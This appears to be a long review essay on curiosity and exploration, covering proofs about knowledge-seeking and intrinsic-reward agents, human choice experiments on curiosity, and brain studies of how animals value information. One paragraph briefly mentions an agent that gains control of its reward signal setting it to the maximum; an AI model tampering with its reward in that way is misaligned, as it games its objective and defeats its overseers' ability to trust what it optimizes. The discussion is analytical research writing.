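*Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents for Stochastic Environments* (Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter, 2013) showed that noise attracts agents of the older type and offered a replacement that maximizes information gain. The new agent's hypotheses can include every random environment that a computer program could simulate. It initially gives simpler hypotheses more weight, so a hypothesis whose shortest program is ten bits longer gets about a thousandth as much. Orseau and colleagues proved that this agent does not treat noise as information and that it learns to predict the consequences of actions it does not take, which an ordinary reward-seeking agent need not learn.

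The new agent also avoids traps, meaning situations it cannot escape. If every action in a trap leads to the same observation, there is nothing more to learn there, so the trap has no value to an agent that maximizes information gain. An agent that maximizes only prediction accuracy might enter such a trap, because it could predict everything there perfectly. The new agent can only avoid traps that its beliefs give it some reason to expect.

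Orseau gave Muehlhauser another argument for knowledge as a goal: an agent cannot fake it. An agent that gains control of its reward signal can set it to the maximum. But an agent seeking knowledge learns nothing by reading back what it wrote into its environment, because it already knows what it will read. Building a machine that tosses coins would surprise the agent without giving it any knowledge.

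Nobody can run this agent as defined, because no algorithm can find the shortest program for every hypothesis. *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (2015) proves that near-optimal versions are limit computable, which means a program can produce a series of guesses about the best action that eventually settles on a good one. There is no general way to tell when it has settled.

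Most designers also want their agents to earn extrinsic reward. Tor Lattimore's BayesExp, which Aslanides and colleagues describe, combines exploration and reward without a weighted sum. The agent explores for a while when the information it expects to gain exceeds a threshold, which shrinks over time, and otherwise it pursues reward. In a broad class of environments, the agent's average shortfall from the best possible policy goes to zero.

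Guarantees of this general kind can require dangerous exploration. *Curiosity Killed the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) proves that an agent certain to approach optimal reward in every computable environment will eventually be destroyed or incapacitated, under an assumption about the environment it is actually in. To be sure that no untried action is better, the agent has to keep trying new ones, and some of them may be irreversible.

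### The alarm that may never ring

Orseau and colleagues' guarantee about untaken actions applies from the agent's current situation onward, so an agent that has gone through a one-way door may learn to predict everything on the far side without ever finding out what it left behind. Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett (2026), in *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?*, count this as a failure to explore. They judge a policy by whether the record of what the agent saw could be used to reproduce the records it would have collected by acting differently from the start. One policy is strictly better than another if its record can be used to reproduce the other's, with the right probabilities in every possible world, but not the reverse.

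The main example is a machine with an alarm and a display. The alarm rings once after an unknown delay, or never. The agent assigns a probability of 1/2 to the alarm never ringing, 1/4 to it ringing at the first possible moment, 1/8 at the second, 1/16 at the third, and so on.

The agent has three buttons, one to inspect and two to play, and its first press permanently sets the machine's mode. If the agent inspects, the display shows a digit in a colour chosen by a coin toss, then goes dark for good. The digit reveals whether the alarm will ever ring. If the agent presses either play button, the display stays on, but the first digit and its colour are random and reveal nothing.

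From then on, the machine alternates between the display and the alarm. At each display step in play mode, the digit depends on which button the agent has just pressed, and a new coin toss decides the colour. At each alarm step, in both modes, the agent observes whether the alarm is ringing. The agent knows all these rules in advance and is uncertain only about when the alarm will ring, if ever.

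An agent that inspected can reproduce the record of an agent that played by copying its own alarm observations, filling in the digits from the known rule and tossing a coin for the colours. An agent that played cannot recover the answer to the inspection, because an alarm could still come after any finite stretch of silence. Viteri and colleagues measure this loss as the error in reproducing the answer in the worst possible world. If an agent inspects with probability s, the error is (1 − s)/2, which is zero for an agent that always inspects and 1/2, no better than a coin toss, for one that never does.

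Viteri and colleagues prove that every policy that maximizes surprise skips inspection, whatever the discount factor. The first observation carries 2 bits of surprise in either mode, since both the digit and the colour are unpredictable, so inspecting has no advantage at the start. Afterwards, the random colour gives 1 bit of surprise at every display step in play mode, while the dark display gives none. The alarm also surprises an agent more if it has not inspected, because it knows less about the alarm. The first alarm step carries 0.81 bits of surprise on average for an agent that skipped inspection and 0.5 for one that inspected.

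Count bonuses have a similar effect. An agent that inspects will ever see at most two observations other than "nothing", so its bonus soon comes almost entirely from one very familiar observation. The active display provides more variety. Over 1,000 steps, inspecting can earn a total bonus of at most about 65, while always pressing one particular play button earns at least 85. For every horizon of 64 steps or more, the policies with the highest total all skip inspection. Over an infinite horizon without discounting, every policy's total is infinite, so the bonus does not distinguish between them.

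The random colours don't affect empowerment, so it fails for a different reason. In play mode the agent can choose the digit, which gives it 1 bit of influence at each display step, and it loses that influence for good if it inspects. Whether this is a failure depends on what the designer wants. The proof shows only that keeping options open, which empowerment rewards, can differ from finding things out.

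For learning progress, Viteri and colleagues prove a weaker result with another machine. One of its two buttons reveals a hidden bit and the other returns a random bit. The machine then repeats its first output forever. Without information about which button is which, a compressor cannot distinguish a record of the hidden bit from a record of the random one. So for at least one wiring of the buttons, some policy earns the maximum compression progress while pressing the random button. Other policies may earn the same maximum, and the result does not cover a compressor that starts with a description of the possible machines.

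The alarm result depends on judging the agent by the worst case. After ten silent alarm steps, an agent that never inspected should assign a probability of only about 1 in 1,000 to a later alarm. That is certain enough for practical purposes, although the agent would still be wrong about some machine in the set. The example proves that these bonuses can reward a strictly less informative policy, but not that the missing information is usually worth much.

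### When information gain succeeds

Information gain favours inspection on the alarm machine for any finite horizon and any discount factor below 1. Inspection earns 1 bit at once. By the end of the third alarm step, an agent that inspected has gained 1.88 bits on average, against 1.59 for one that did not. But both totals approach 2 bits, the agent's entire initial uncertainty. Over an infinite horizon without discounting, all policies tie, so an agent that maximizes the total may or may not inspect.

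The exact measure of belief change also matters. Viteri and colleagues describe a separate environment with four hidden bits, each equally likely to be 0 or 1. One action reveals all four at once. The other reveals three of them, one at a time, and makes the fourth impossible to learn. An agent that maximizes information gain chooses the first action, because it gains 4 bits instead of 3.

Two other belief-change rewards, both from the 2013 paper by Orseau and colleagues, give the opposite result. One adds up the absolute changes in the probabilities of the sixteen possible combinations. When the agent learns everything at once, the probability of the true combination rises from 1/16 to 1 and the other fifteen fall from 1/16 to 0, a total change of 1.875. When it learns one bit, half of the remaining combinations double in probability and the other half drop to zero, a total change of 1.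 Learning three bits separately therefore gives a total reward of 3, and the agent gives up the fourth bit to get it. The other reward, which compares the square roots of the probabilities, gives 1.76 for three bits learned separately and 1.5 for all four at once.

Information gain avoids this because its expected value at each step equals the expected fall in entropy. These values add up to the total expected fall, so splitting the same evidence into smaller pieces doesn't increase the expected total bonus.

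Viteri and colleagues use this property to prove when undiscounted information gain is a reliable guide. If there are finitely many possible worlds, actions and observations, and the agent initially gives every possible world a nonzero probability, a strictly more informative policy always has a higher total information gain. If some policy can reproduce the records of all the others, only such policies reach the maximum.

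The number of worlds matters because the agent's beliefs determine the weights in an average error over worlds, while the standard of exploration concerns the error in the worst world. With four equally likely worlds, an average error of 1 percent means the error in each world is at most 4 percent. The alarm machine has infinitely many worlds, and those with very late alarms have almost no weight in the average, so the average error can shrink to zero while the worst error remains 1/2.

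The proof extends to an infinite set of worlds if each world has positive probability, the agent's initial uncertainty is finite, and the set is compact. Roughly, compactness means that a sequence of worlds in the set cannot converge to a world outside it. The alarm machines violate this condition because machines with later and later alarms approach one for which inspection indicates that an alarm will come, but it never does. The agent does not consider that machine possible.

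The theorem also requires undiscounted rewards. Suppose one action reveals a random bit now, and another reveals both that bit and a second one, but only after a hundred steps. With γ = 0.99, the two later bits have a discounted value of only 0.73 bits, so an agent that maximizes discounted information gain takes the single bit. Discounting therefore makes the agent learn less here, although it helps on the alarm machine by breaking the tie in favour of inspection.

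Sometimes no bonus can make an agent explore everything. If an agent can read only one of two sealed letters before both burn, it will never learn what is in the other, and a bonus can only determine which letter it reads.

Viteri and colleagues also construct a score that rises with every strict improvement in exploration, even when there are infinitely many worlds. It directly measures how well the agent's record can reproduce what other policies would have seen. But they prove that, even in a simple case with two worlds, no algorithm can calculate such a score accurately for every computable policy.

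They tested simplified versions over a few steps in 22 small sets of worlds, computing the exact best policy for each reward. After five steps, they checked whether each policy's record could reproduce six reference records to within 2 percent. Policies that maximized information gain passed in 8 of the 22 sets, those that maximized a count bonus passed in 5, and random action passed in 4. Two versions of the new score passed in 14 and 16. In an earlier test on ten sets, however, a related score tied with a reward for squared changes in belief on five sets and lost to it on the other five. There is no evidence yet that the new score would be a better bonus in general.

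### From optimal policies to trained agents

All of these proofs concern policies that maximize a bonus perfectly, but a trained agent may never find the best policy. This can help an agent with a surprise bonus, which might settle into inspecting the alarm because it never discovered how large a bonus the display gives. An agent with an information-gain bonus might also miss the inspection by accident.

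The proofs also assume that the agent calculates its bonus from exact probabilities. The information gain from a coin fades because correct beliefs change less and less as the tosses accumulate. Suppose a program instead moves its estimate of the chance of heads a tenth of the way towards each new result. From 0.5 it goes to 0.55 after heads or 0.45 after tails, and it keeps moving however many tosses it sees. A bonus for changes in its forecasts would therefore never fade, even for a fair coin, which is the problem the programmer chose information gain to avoid. The neural networks in practical agents only approximate correct beliefs, so the theorem about noise does not automatically cover them, and their response to noise has to be tested by experiment.

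The alarm result also may not carry over to training, because it concerns a single run in which the first choice is final. Programmers usually restart an environment many times during training. If the same machine restarts with the same alarm, an agent can inspect in one run and play in the next. Its final policy may skip inspection even though its training data already contains the answer. Viteri and colleagues make this point and say their results are not claims about performance in training.

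## Experiments in which people choose what to learn

Researchers have to infer what attracts people from their ratings and choices, whereas a programmer can look up an agent's bonus in its code. The best-known pattern in those ratings and choices is the inverted U.

### The inverted U in trivia, news and infants

Spitzer, Janz and colleagues (2023), in *On the interplay of curiosity, confidence, and importance in knowing information*, repeated Kang and colleagues' trivia experiment with 20 of its questions. Forty-one people rated how curious they were about each answer, how confident they were of knowing it, and how important it would be to know. Curiosity peaked at about 50 percent confidence. But the curve is shallow. A calculation from the published coefficients suggests that it accounts for about 8 percent of the variation in a person's curiosity ratings. A second experiment, in which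 38 people rated questions about COVID-19, also produced an inverted U, but that curve accounts for less than 2 percent of the variation.

In both experiments, importance predicted curiosity better than confidence did. For trivia answers that people considered unimportant, curiosity followed the inverted U, but for important ones it was high at low to moderate confidence and fell as confidence rose. Dubey and Griffiths' quiz experiment is stronger evidence that the curve can change in this way, because they assigned people to the two versions of the quiz. Spitzer and colleagues' participants rated curiosity and importance together, so they may have called some answers important because they were curious about them.

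In *Influence of Topic Knowledge on Curiosity*, Wade and Kidd varied how much people knew about a topic instead of sorting questions by what people already knew. They changed how many sentences of an unfamiliar news story people heard before a decision point and, separately, how many were left. Listeners were most curious when they felt they knew a moderate amount about the topic, and they were less likely to switch away from stories they were curious about.

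In *The Goldilocks Effect*, Kidd, Piantadosi and Aslin (2012) showed infants sequences of events and calculated how surprising each event would be to a learner who had seen the sequence so far. The infants tended to look away from very predictable and very surprising events. They were most likely to keep watching when an event had about 1.25 bits of surprise, or a probability of about 42 percent.

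Results from other looking studies are less consistent. In *Co-dependency of exchanged behaviors is a cue for agency attribution in 10-month-olds*, infants looked most at a target object when an entity's signals were fairly predictable but not perfectly so. The effect was moderate (f = 0.24, or about 5 percent of the variation), and looking at the entity itself did not show this pattern. The experiment also tested whether infants treat the entity as an agent, so looking at the object may not indicate curiosity about the signals. In *Infants' Looking to Surprising Events*, Yeung, Denison and Johnson (2016) showed infants aged 8 to 11 months a coloured ball being drawn from a container in which none, half or all of the balls were that colour. The infants looked at the whole scene for about as long in each case, but the likelihood of the draw affected how long they looked at particular parts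 of it.

In *Macaques preferentially attend to intermediately surprising information*, monkeys were quickest to look at moderately surprising events when the researchers calculated surprise from how often each event had occurred overall. When the researchers calculated it from which event usually followed which, the monkeys' speed varied little with surprise after controlling for other factors. So whether response times form a U-shaped curve can depend on how researchers measure surprise.

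FitzGibbon and colleagues call the evidence on knowledge gaps very inconsistent, because curiosity peaks in some studies when people feel close to an answer, in others at intermediate knowledge, and in others when the gap is large. This may be partly because the studies measure different things. In their 2025 review, Ten and colleagues list confidence, competence, complexity, surprise and exposure time as measures of knowledge. Being half sure of a trivia answer differs from watching an event with a 42 percent chance of occurring, even though both count as intermediate.

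An average curve can also combine different kinds of people. In a study by Jordan Litman and colleagues that the same review describes, people who said they were often curious because they enjoy learning were more curious about questions they could not answer at all, while those who said they were often curious because not knowing bothers them were more curious about answers on the tip of their tongue.

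### Four guessing games, one of them random

Trivia questions test separate facts, so people have little chance to improve by answering them. *Humans monitor learning progress in curiosity-driven exploration* (Ten, Kaushik and colleagues, 2021) used games that people could practise. On each turn, a participant picked one of four families of cartoon monsters, saw a random member of that family, guessed which of two foods it liked, and found out whether the guess was right. After 15 compulsory turns with each family, participants chose freely for 250 turns. They earned $1 whatever their score.

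The 382 participants were in two groups. One group heard only how the games worked. The other also heard that they should try to learn as much as possible about all four families, and that a test would follow. They divided their free turns as follows:

| Game | What determined the monster's food | Told to prepare for a test (196 people) | Left free (186 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The only feature that varied | 20.6% | 33.0% |
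| 2 | One of two features that varied | 19.3% | 21.4% |
| 3 | Two features in combination | 23.2% | 22.2% |
| 4 | Chance | 36.9% | 23.4% |

In the fourth game, the computer assigned the food at random each time a monster appeared, so memorizing the monsters did not help. The people preparing for a test spent about 92 of their 250 turns on this game. This looks like the noisy-TV problem, but the instructions may partly explain it. People who expected a test on all four families had reason to think that the fourth followed a rule and, given their poor results, that it needed the most work.

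The people left free preferred the easiest game. They spent about 59 turns on the random game, close to the 62 or 63 expected if they had picked games blindly. So as a group they neither strongly favored the random game nor avoided it.

Preparing for a test helped people learn despite the wasted turns. Ten and colleagues counted a game as mastered when someone got at least 13 of 15 guesses right. In the test group, 88 of 196 people (45 percent) mastered all three learnable games, compared with 52 of 186 (28 percent) in the free group. Among people who mastered fewer than three, those in the test group tended to choose games that were too hard, while those in the free group tended to choose games that were too easy. The 52 people who mastered all three without being asked to learn divided their time much like the successful people in the test group.

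### Separating percent correct from learning progress

A person who keeps choosing a difficult game may like difficulty or may like improving. To separate these motives, Ten and colleagues modelled the value of each game to a person as

U = w₁·PC + w₂·LP

where PC is the proportion of correct guesses in the last 15 turns of that game. LP, the learning progress, is the difference between the proportion correct in the first ten of those turns and in the last nine. (The two stretches overlap by four turns.) The higher a game's value, the more likely the model is to predict that the person will choose it next.

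Suppose a player has mastered game 1, so her PC there is 1 and her LP is 0. In game 3 she got 10 of 15 guesses right, including 5 of the first ten and 8 of the last nine, so her PC is 0.67 and her LP is 0.39. In the random game her PC is about 0.5. She will choose the random game most often if she likes only difficulty (w₁ = −1 and w₂ = 0), and game 3 most often if she likes only progress (w₁ = 0 and w₂ = 1).

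But the measure of learning progress (LP) still picks up some noise. Ten and colleagues counted the size of a change in performance, whether up or down, so that a game could become attractive again when someone started to forget it. In the random game, luck alone therefore produces an average LP of about 0.14. A player who cares only about LP would choose the random game more often than a game she had mastered.

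The researchers fitted the weights separately for 365 people, leaving out 17 who had mastered nothing. They compared models by AIC, a score that rewards fit and penalizes extra parameters, with lower scores being better. The model with both terms averaged 492, compared with 693 for random choice. This corresponds to a typical probability of about 38 percent for the choices people actually made, compared with 25 percent for random choice. The model also had the best score for 71 percent of the test group and 74 percent of the free group, beating models with only one term.

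This is good evidence that changes in performance help predict people's choices, even when the model includes how well they are doing. Changes in performance still helped predict choices when Ten and colleagues added a term for familiarity, to account for people returning to a game because they have played it a lot.

The better fit does not show that people generally seek progress, because a model with both terms can also better fit people who avoid it. On a scale from −1 to 1, the average weight on learning progress was 0.08 in the free group and 0.06 in the test group, with a standard deviation of about 0.6 in both. Many people must therefore have had negative weights, so they tended to leave games in which their performance was changing. The average weight on percent correct was 0.26 in the free group and −0.23 in the test group, which matches the free group's preference for easy games.

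Ten and colleagues also compared people whose choices mainly followed progress with people who mainly chose games they were bad at. Among the progress followers, 64 percent mastered all three learnable games, compared with 35 percent of the other group. The progress followers also had a weaker preference for the random game over game 3, and those left free preferred game 3. The researchers conclude that sensitivity to progress protects learners from wasting time on unlearnable tasks. That is plausible, but people weren't assigned to follow progress. Someone who is good at working out rules will improve at game 3 and may stay with it for a reason other than progress, so ability could explain both the fitted weight on progress and the better result.

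### Four-year-olds and fast-moving dots

Poli, Meyer and colleagues (2024), in *Exploration in 4-year-old children is guided by learning progress and novelty*, adapted the problem for preschool children. Three characters hid behind a hedge on a touchscreen, and the child chose one and tapped where they thought it would reappear. Each character had a usual hiding place, with some random variation, and sometimes moved to a new one. Children could switch characters whenever they liked and got no reward for a correct guess. The researchers analysed data from 87 of the 102 children they recruited.

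When children switched, they tended to pick characters they had played with less and characters they could expect to learn more from, as estimated with a model. A one-unit increase in novelty raised the odds of choosing a character by 34 percent, and a one-unit increase in expected progress raised them by 42 percent. The evidence for expected progress is weaker, since its 95 percent interval runs from 2 to 99 percent. The size of the expected error had no clear effect, so the children did not seem to be seeking surprise for its own sake.

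The children did not improve on average, which makes the result harder to interpret. The model counts a drop in error from one guess to the next as progress, but the hiding places varied randomly, so some of those drops must have been luck. Children who did improve were more likely to leave a character when they were making little progress. The paper describes the result for the other children in two opposite ways, but the sign of the coefficient indicates that they were more likely to leave when progress was high. Poli and colleagues did not preregister the analysis.

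Learning progress can guide people only if they can detect it. Baranes, Oudeyer and Gottlieb (2014), in *The effects of task difficulty, novelty and the size of the search*, tested this with a simple video game. Dots moved across a screen, and players pressed a key as each one crossed the centre. The 52 participants chose the speed of each game from either 7 or 64 options. They had to complete at least 70 games and play for at least 20 minutes, but their pay did not depend on their choices or scores.

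Most players started with slow games and moved to faster ones. With 64 options, this may partly reflect the layout, because the slowest games were at the top left of the screen, where people start reading. Players also repeated games, especially hard ones, more often than they would have if they had chosen at random. Some players could request a new sequence of dots at the same speed. They mostly did so for games they played well, and practised the same sequence when a game was hard.

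Most players also tried the fastest games, in which they caught only about a tenth of the dots. A learner who seeks only progress would have no reason to keep playing them, but a person has to try a game to find out that it is impossible. Baranes and colleagues think the players wanted to improve and also to know the limits of what was available.

After the session, players in one group rated how much they had improved at five of the games. Their ratings barely correlated with their actual improvement (r = 0.10) but clearly correlated with their average score (r = 0.58), so they seem to have mistaken high scores for improvement. Actual improvement was small, which left little to notice, and Baranes and colleagues suggest that people may track progress better when learning is fast or explicit. The monster game was closer to these conditions, since a player who works out a rule can go from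 guessing to near-perfect scores in a few turns.

### Effort changes the search but not the rating

If curiosity depends on how much people expect to learn, it should fall when an answer is harder to get. Liquin (2026), in *More Time and Effort, Same Curiosity*, tested this prediction in three preregistered experiments with 419 people. In the first, participants knew they would have to press a key 15 or 60 times to see the answer to a trivia question. In the second, they revealed the answer one letter at a time, with 3 or 12 presses per letter, and rated their curiosity after the first letter. In the third, they saw the answer only if they solved an easy or hard word-search puzzle within nine seconds.

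Some participants in the second and third experiments could skip the task and the answer. The average curiosity ratings, on a scale from 1 to 7, and the proportion of questions for which people chose to do the task were:

| Task | Curiosity, low effort | Curiosity, high effort | Chose the task, low effort | Chose the task, high effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Key presses, compulsory | 3.53 | 3.56 | – | – |
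| Letter by letter, compulsory | 4.36 | 4.20 | – | – |
| Letter by letter, optional | 3.49 | 3.43 | 49% | 41% |
| Word search, compulsory | 4.18 | 4.17 | – | – |
| Word search, optional | 4.08 | 3.95 | 91% | 80% |

Effort made people less willing to pursue an answer but had little or no effect on how curious they said they were. In the first experiment, the data were 133 times as likely under a model with no average effect of effort on curiosity as under a model with one. In the compulsory part of the second experiment, however, people who were very confident of the answer were somewhat more curious when the answer took fewer presses. The answer's first letter may have supported their guess and made them want to confirm it.

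The word-search result is the most difficult to reconcile with theories based on expected learning. People solved 95 percent of the easy puzzles they attempted but only 42 percent of the hard ones, so they were much less likely to learn anything from a hard puzzle. Liquin suggests that people rate how much they would like to learn if they got the answer, and ignore the chance of not getting it.

This may not hold for other kinds of effort. Pressing a key 60 times had nothing to do with the question, and it took only about eight seconds longer than pressing it 15 times. In a chemistry course, the effort comes from the material and may suggest that progress will be slow. Liquin thinks effort could affect curiosity in such cases.

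### Paying for answers of no use

People also satisfy their curiosity when doing so is more unpleasant than pressing a key. FitzGibbon and colleagues describe an experiment in which Hsee and Ruan gave people joke pens, some of which delivered a small electric shock when clicked. People were more likely to click the pens when they did not know which ones would shock them. Boredom alone would not explain this difference. Hsee and Ruan found the same pattern with unpleasant sounds, such as fingernails on a chalkboard, and with pictures of insects.

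In another experiment, Lau and colleagues offered people food, trivia answers or the secrets of magic tricks at the risk of an electric shock. People sometimes took the risk to satisfy curiosity, as they did to satisfy hunger.

People also choose to learn things that are unpleasant to know or see. In a study by Oosterwijk, people chose which of two small pictures to enlarge. They picked negative pictures, such as open wounds and war scenes, over neutral or positive ones at least 30 percent of the time. FitzGibbon, Komiya and Murayama ran a gambling game in which players tried to stop just before a hidden limit and could then find out how much more they could have won. Players worked, accepted delays and paid money to find out, although the information could not help them later and made them feel worse than if they had not looked.

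The players may not have foreseen how they would feel. That explanation is less convincing for a study by Kruger and Evans, in which people wanted to eavesdrop on conversations about themselves even when they expected to hear something insulting. They were more willing to eavesdrop if they could do it immediately than if they had to wait.

FitzGibbon and colleagues explain these choices by distinguishing wanting from liking. A person with an addiction may feel a strong urge for a drug they no longer enjoy, and curiosity may produce a similar urge for an answer. The preference for immediate information fits this account. But the urge for food depends on hunger, and FitzGibbon and colleagues acknowledge that it is unclear what bodily state would play the same role for information. Uncertainty is a candidate, but it would also increase an ordinary, calculated wish to know, so its effect on choices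 would not show whether people feel an urge or a calculated wish. Golman and Loewenstein's theory can also explain some of these choices without a separate urge, because a person may accept slightly bad news to end unpleasant uncertainty.

### What a single session can measure

Like most measures of curiosity, the choice experiments each took a single session, so they reveal little about interest. The four-year-olds played for about four minutes on average, and even the monster game took at most an hour.

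Online participants may also have reasons to finish quickly. In the monster game, people who earned $1 however well they played might have preferred the easiest game because it required the least thought. Liquin excluded 81 of 500 people, most for failing attention checks. Such exclusions make the data cleaner, but probably also remove some of the least interested people. Spitzer and colleagues went further and excluded people who asked to see every answer or none.

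People's choices can also differ from their curiosity ratings. In Liquin's letter-by-letter task, people skipped the answers to 17 percent of the questions they had given the highest curiosity rating. In the word-search task, they attempted the puzzle for 57 percent of the questions they had given the lowest rating, probably because the puzzles were fun. A researcher who counted only choices would have recorded those attempts as curiosity about the trivia.

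## Brain studies of the value of information

Choices alone do not show whether people seek information from an urge to know or from calculation, so neuroscientists have also recorded brain activity while an animal or a person decides whether to learn something.

Many of these studies use a version of the monkey task that Kidd and Hayden describe, in which the subject can learn early which reward is coming but cannot change it. Bromberg-Martin and Hikosaka (2009), in *Midbrain dopamine neurons signal preference for advance information about upcoming rewards*, trained two monkeys to pick one of two coloured targets by looking at it. A few seconds later the monkey got a large or a small drink of water, with equal probability whichever target it had picked. While it waited, it saw a shape, which indicated the size of the drink if it had picked the informative target and was random if it had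 picked the other. Within days, one monkey was choosing the informative target about 80 percent of the time and the other almost always.

A monkey that knows how much water is coming might get its mouth ready and enjoy the drink more. To control for this, the researchers ran another task in which an informative shape always appeared well before the drink, so the monkey had time to prepare on every trial. It could choose only between knowing immediately and knowing a little later. Both monkeys preferred to know immediately. When the researchers swapped the meanings of the colours, the monkeys changed their choices to match.

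### Dopamine neurons and the prospect of information

Dopamine neurons in the midbrain help animals learn which actions lead to reward. They fire a burst when events turn out better than expected, briefly fall quiet when events turn out worse, and otherwise respond little. This signal is a reward prediction error, which, unlike a surprise bonus, is negative when events turn out worse than expected.

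If the large drink is 0.8 ml and the small one 0.2 ml, the monkey expects 0.5 ml on average. A shape that signals the large drink produces a prediction error of +0.3 ml, and one that signals the small drink produces an error of −0.3 ml. A random shape doesn't change the expected amount, so the error occurs only when the drink arrives. Bromberg-Martin and Hikosaka recorded from 47 cells that they presumed to be dopamine neurons based on their electrical activity. The cells' responses generally followed this pattern.

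The neurons also responded earlier, when only the targets were visible. On trials with just one target available, a typical neuron fired more for the informative target and less for the other, although both led to the same amount of water on average. The neurons thus reacted to the prospect of information much as they react to the prospect of extra water.

This response was stronger when the monkey's preference for information was stronger. Neurons distinguished the targets more sharply in the monkey that almost always chose information, although a comparison of two animals is weak evidence. In the other monkey, the distinction was sharper in sessions when it chose information more often (a correlation of 0.44). The neurons' responses to water did not vary with this preference, so they were probably not just more responsive overall in those sessions.

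As Bromberg-Martin and Hikosaka acknowledge, none of this explains why the monkeys value information. One rival explanation doesn't assume that they want to know. Suppose a monkey assigns a value of p² to a shape that promises the large drink with probability p, which gives extra weight to shapes that make the drink nearly certain. The informative shapes are then worth 1 or 0, for an average of 0.5, while a random shape, which leaves p at 0.5, is worth 0.25. The monkey would pick the informative target because it values the good shape so highly. The same overweighting of good outcomes could make an animal fond of gambling, and monkeys in similar experiments often prefer a variable reward to a fixed one.

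### What information costs people and monkeys

If one mechanism produced both preferences, animals that avoid risk should care less about information. Bromberg-Martin, Feng and colleagues (2024) could test this in *A neural mechanism for conserved value computations integrating information and rewards* because they gave nearly the same task to 565 people and four monkeys. Each offer showed four possible rewards, and the subject would receive one of them at random. The offer's colour or texture indicated whether a cue would reveal the outcome early. The rewards were coins for people and juice for monkeys.

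People chose the informative offer 69 percent of the time. On average they were willing to give up 1 cent for it, or 17 percent of the average offer. One monkey gave up about 0.05 ml of juice, or 16 percent. Most of the people avoided risk and most of the monkeys sought it, yet both species generally valued information more when the reward was more uncertain. The pattern also held separately for people who avoided risk, sought it or were indifferent to it. This is good evidence against the p² explanation.

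On average, people were willing to pay more for information about a reward when the reward was uncertain, but the effect of uncertainty was positive in 60 percent of people and statistically clear in only 12 percent. People were willing to pay 1.06 cents when the reward was uncertain and 0.72 cents when it was already certain, so about two-thirds of the price was not for news about the reward. Bromberg-Martin and colleagues suggest that some people wanted an extra visual cue or confirmation that the money would arrive.

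The same laboratory, led by Ilya Monosov, had already found brain circuits that deal specifically with information. In *A neural network for information seeking*, White, Bromberg-Martin and colleagues (2019) recorded from neurons in monkeys' anterior cingulate cortex, near the front of the brain, and in connected parts of the basal ganglia, deeper structures involved in choosing actions. The neurons' activity reflected uncertainty about the reward and anticipation of when information would arrive, and it increased before the monkey looked towards the source of the information.

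But an animal choosing between more juice and earlier information has to compare the two. Bromberg-Martin and colleagues looked for the result of that comparison in the lateral habenula, a small brain structure that influences dopamine neurons. They recorded from 375 neurons there and from 294 in the pallidum, a part of the basal ganglia that sends signals to the habenula. Some pallidum neurons responded to information but not juice, some responded to juice but not information, and others partly combined the two. Many habenula neurons tracked the offer's total value to the monkey, firing less for better offers.

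The researchers then passed a weak current into the habenula while the monkeys looked at an offer. Current during the second of two offers made the monkeys less likely to choose that offer, as if it contained 0.16 ml less juice for one animal and 0.04 ml less for the other. Current during the first offer had no clear effect. The habenula therefore probably influences the choice, though the current may also have excited nerve fibres that only pass through it. The experiment does not isolate the habenula's effect on the value of information, because the current acted as if it subtracted a fixed amount from the value of the whole offer.

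### Mice that give up water

Bussell, Badman and colleagues (2023), in *Representations of the intrinsic value of information in mouse orbitofrontal cortex*, adapted the task for thirsty mice. A mouse poked its nose into a central port, where an odour signalled whether to go left, go right or choose. Both side ports gave water on a quarter of trials, after a ten-second wait. A further odour indicated whether water was coming at one port, while the odours at the other port gave no information about it.

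The mice chose the informative port on 78 percent of free choices. They still preferred it after the researchers swapped the sides, and when it gave less water, up to a difference of 4 to 6 microlitres. The preference does not seem to come from being able to leave the port after bad news. In a version that signalled the outcome two seconds ahead on every trial, mice left both ports during the wait and still chose information 81 percent of the time.

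The preference weakened when the wait was shorter. *Brain Cells Signaling the Value of Knowledge Discovered in Mice*, from Columbia's Zuckerman Institute, treats this as some evidence that animals dislike uncertainty, since a longer wait means more uncertainty. But a longer wait also gives a mouse that expects water more time to look forward to it, so the result fits both explanations.

In seven mice, Bussell and colleagues imaged 1,138 neurons in the orbitofrontal cortex, a region behind the forehead that helps animals compare options. About 19 percent responded differently depending on whether an odour signalled that information was coming, and 21 percent depending on whether it signalled water. The two groups overlapped about as much as expected by chance.

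In another test, the mice smelled odours at the central port that signalled information, no information, a large drink or a small one. A program trained on the neural activity could tell information trials from no-information trials with 69 percent accuracy. The same program was only 42 percent accurate at telling large drinks from small ones, when guessing would give about 50 percent. The brain can therefore represent expected information separately from expected water, even though the mouse trades one against the other.

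The imaging does not show that these neurons cause the choice. Experiments inhibiting brain areas in rats point to a special role for the anterior cingulate cortex, but not the orbitofrontal cortex, in choices involving information. The mouse study appeared in *Nature Neuroscience* in July 2026. Researchers whom Thau (2026) interviewed for *Wouldn’t you like to know?* value it mainly because mice allow experiments, such as genetic manipulation, that are difficult or impossible in monkeys.

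### Scans of curious people

Most studies of people use functional magnetic resonance imaging, which measures changes in blood oxygen as a sign of neural activity. A scan covers the whole brain, but each small cube of the image averages the activity of a huge number of neurons.

Kang and colleagues scanned people as they read trivia questions. The caudate, part of the striatum, was more active when people were more curious. The striatum also responds to money and food. In a follow-up experiment, people remembered answers better a week or two later if they had been curious about them. Matthias Gruber, Bernard Gelman and Charan Ranganath found in 2014 that the midbrain and the nucleus accumbens, another part of the striatum, were more active while people waited for answers they were curious about. The researchers also showed an unrelated face during each wait, and people later recognized a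 face better if they had seen it while curious. Curiosity therefore seems to help people remember even unrelated things they see while curious, which would be hard to explain if they just studied interesting answers harder.

Better memory fits the idea that curiosity triggers dopamine release, since dopamine also strengthens memories of rewarding events. But blood-oxygen scans do not measure dopamine.

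### Good news, bad news and missed chances

In a 2018 study, Caroline Charpentier, Bromberg-Martin and Tali Sharot scanned the brains of people who could learn the outcomes of lotteries early. Some lotteries were likely to bring good news and others bad. People chose to learn the outcome more often when they expected good news, and some paid to stay ignorant of bad news. The reward circuitry, including the midbrain, responded to the chance of learning about likely gains as if it were valuable, but not to the chance of learning about likely losses. The orbitofrontal cortex responded to the chance to learn in both cases.

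This pattern could explain why someone can want to know a test result yet refuse to see it, if one part of the brain responds to the chance to learn and another to how the news is likely to feel. Sharot and Sunstein's distinction between how information affects understanding and how it affects feelings is similar, but the scans do not establish that the two regions calculate these effects.

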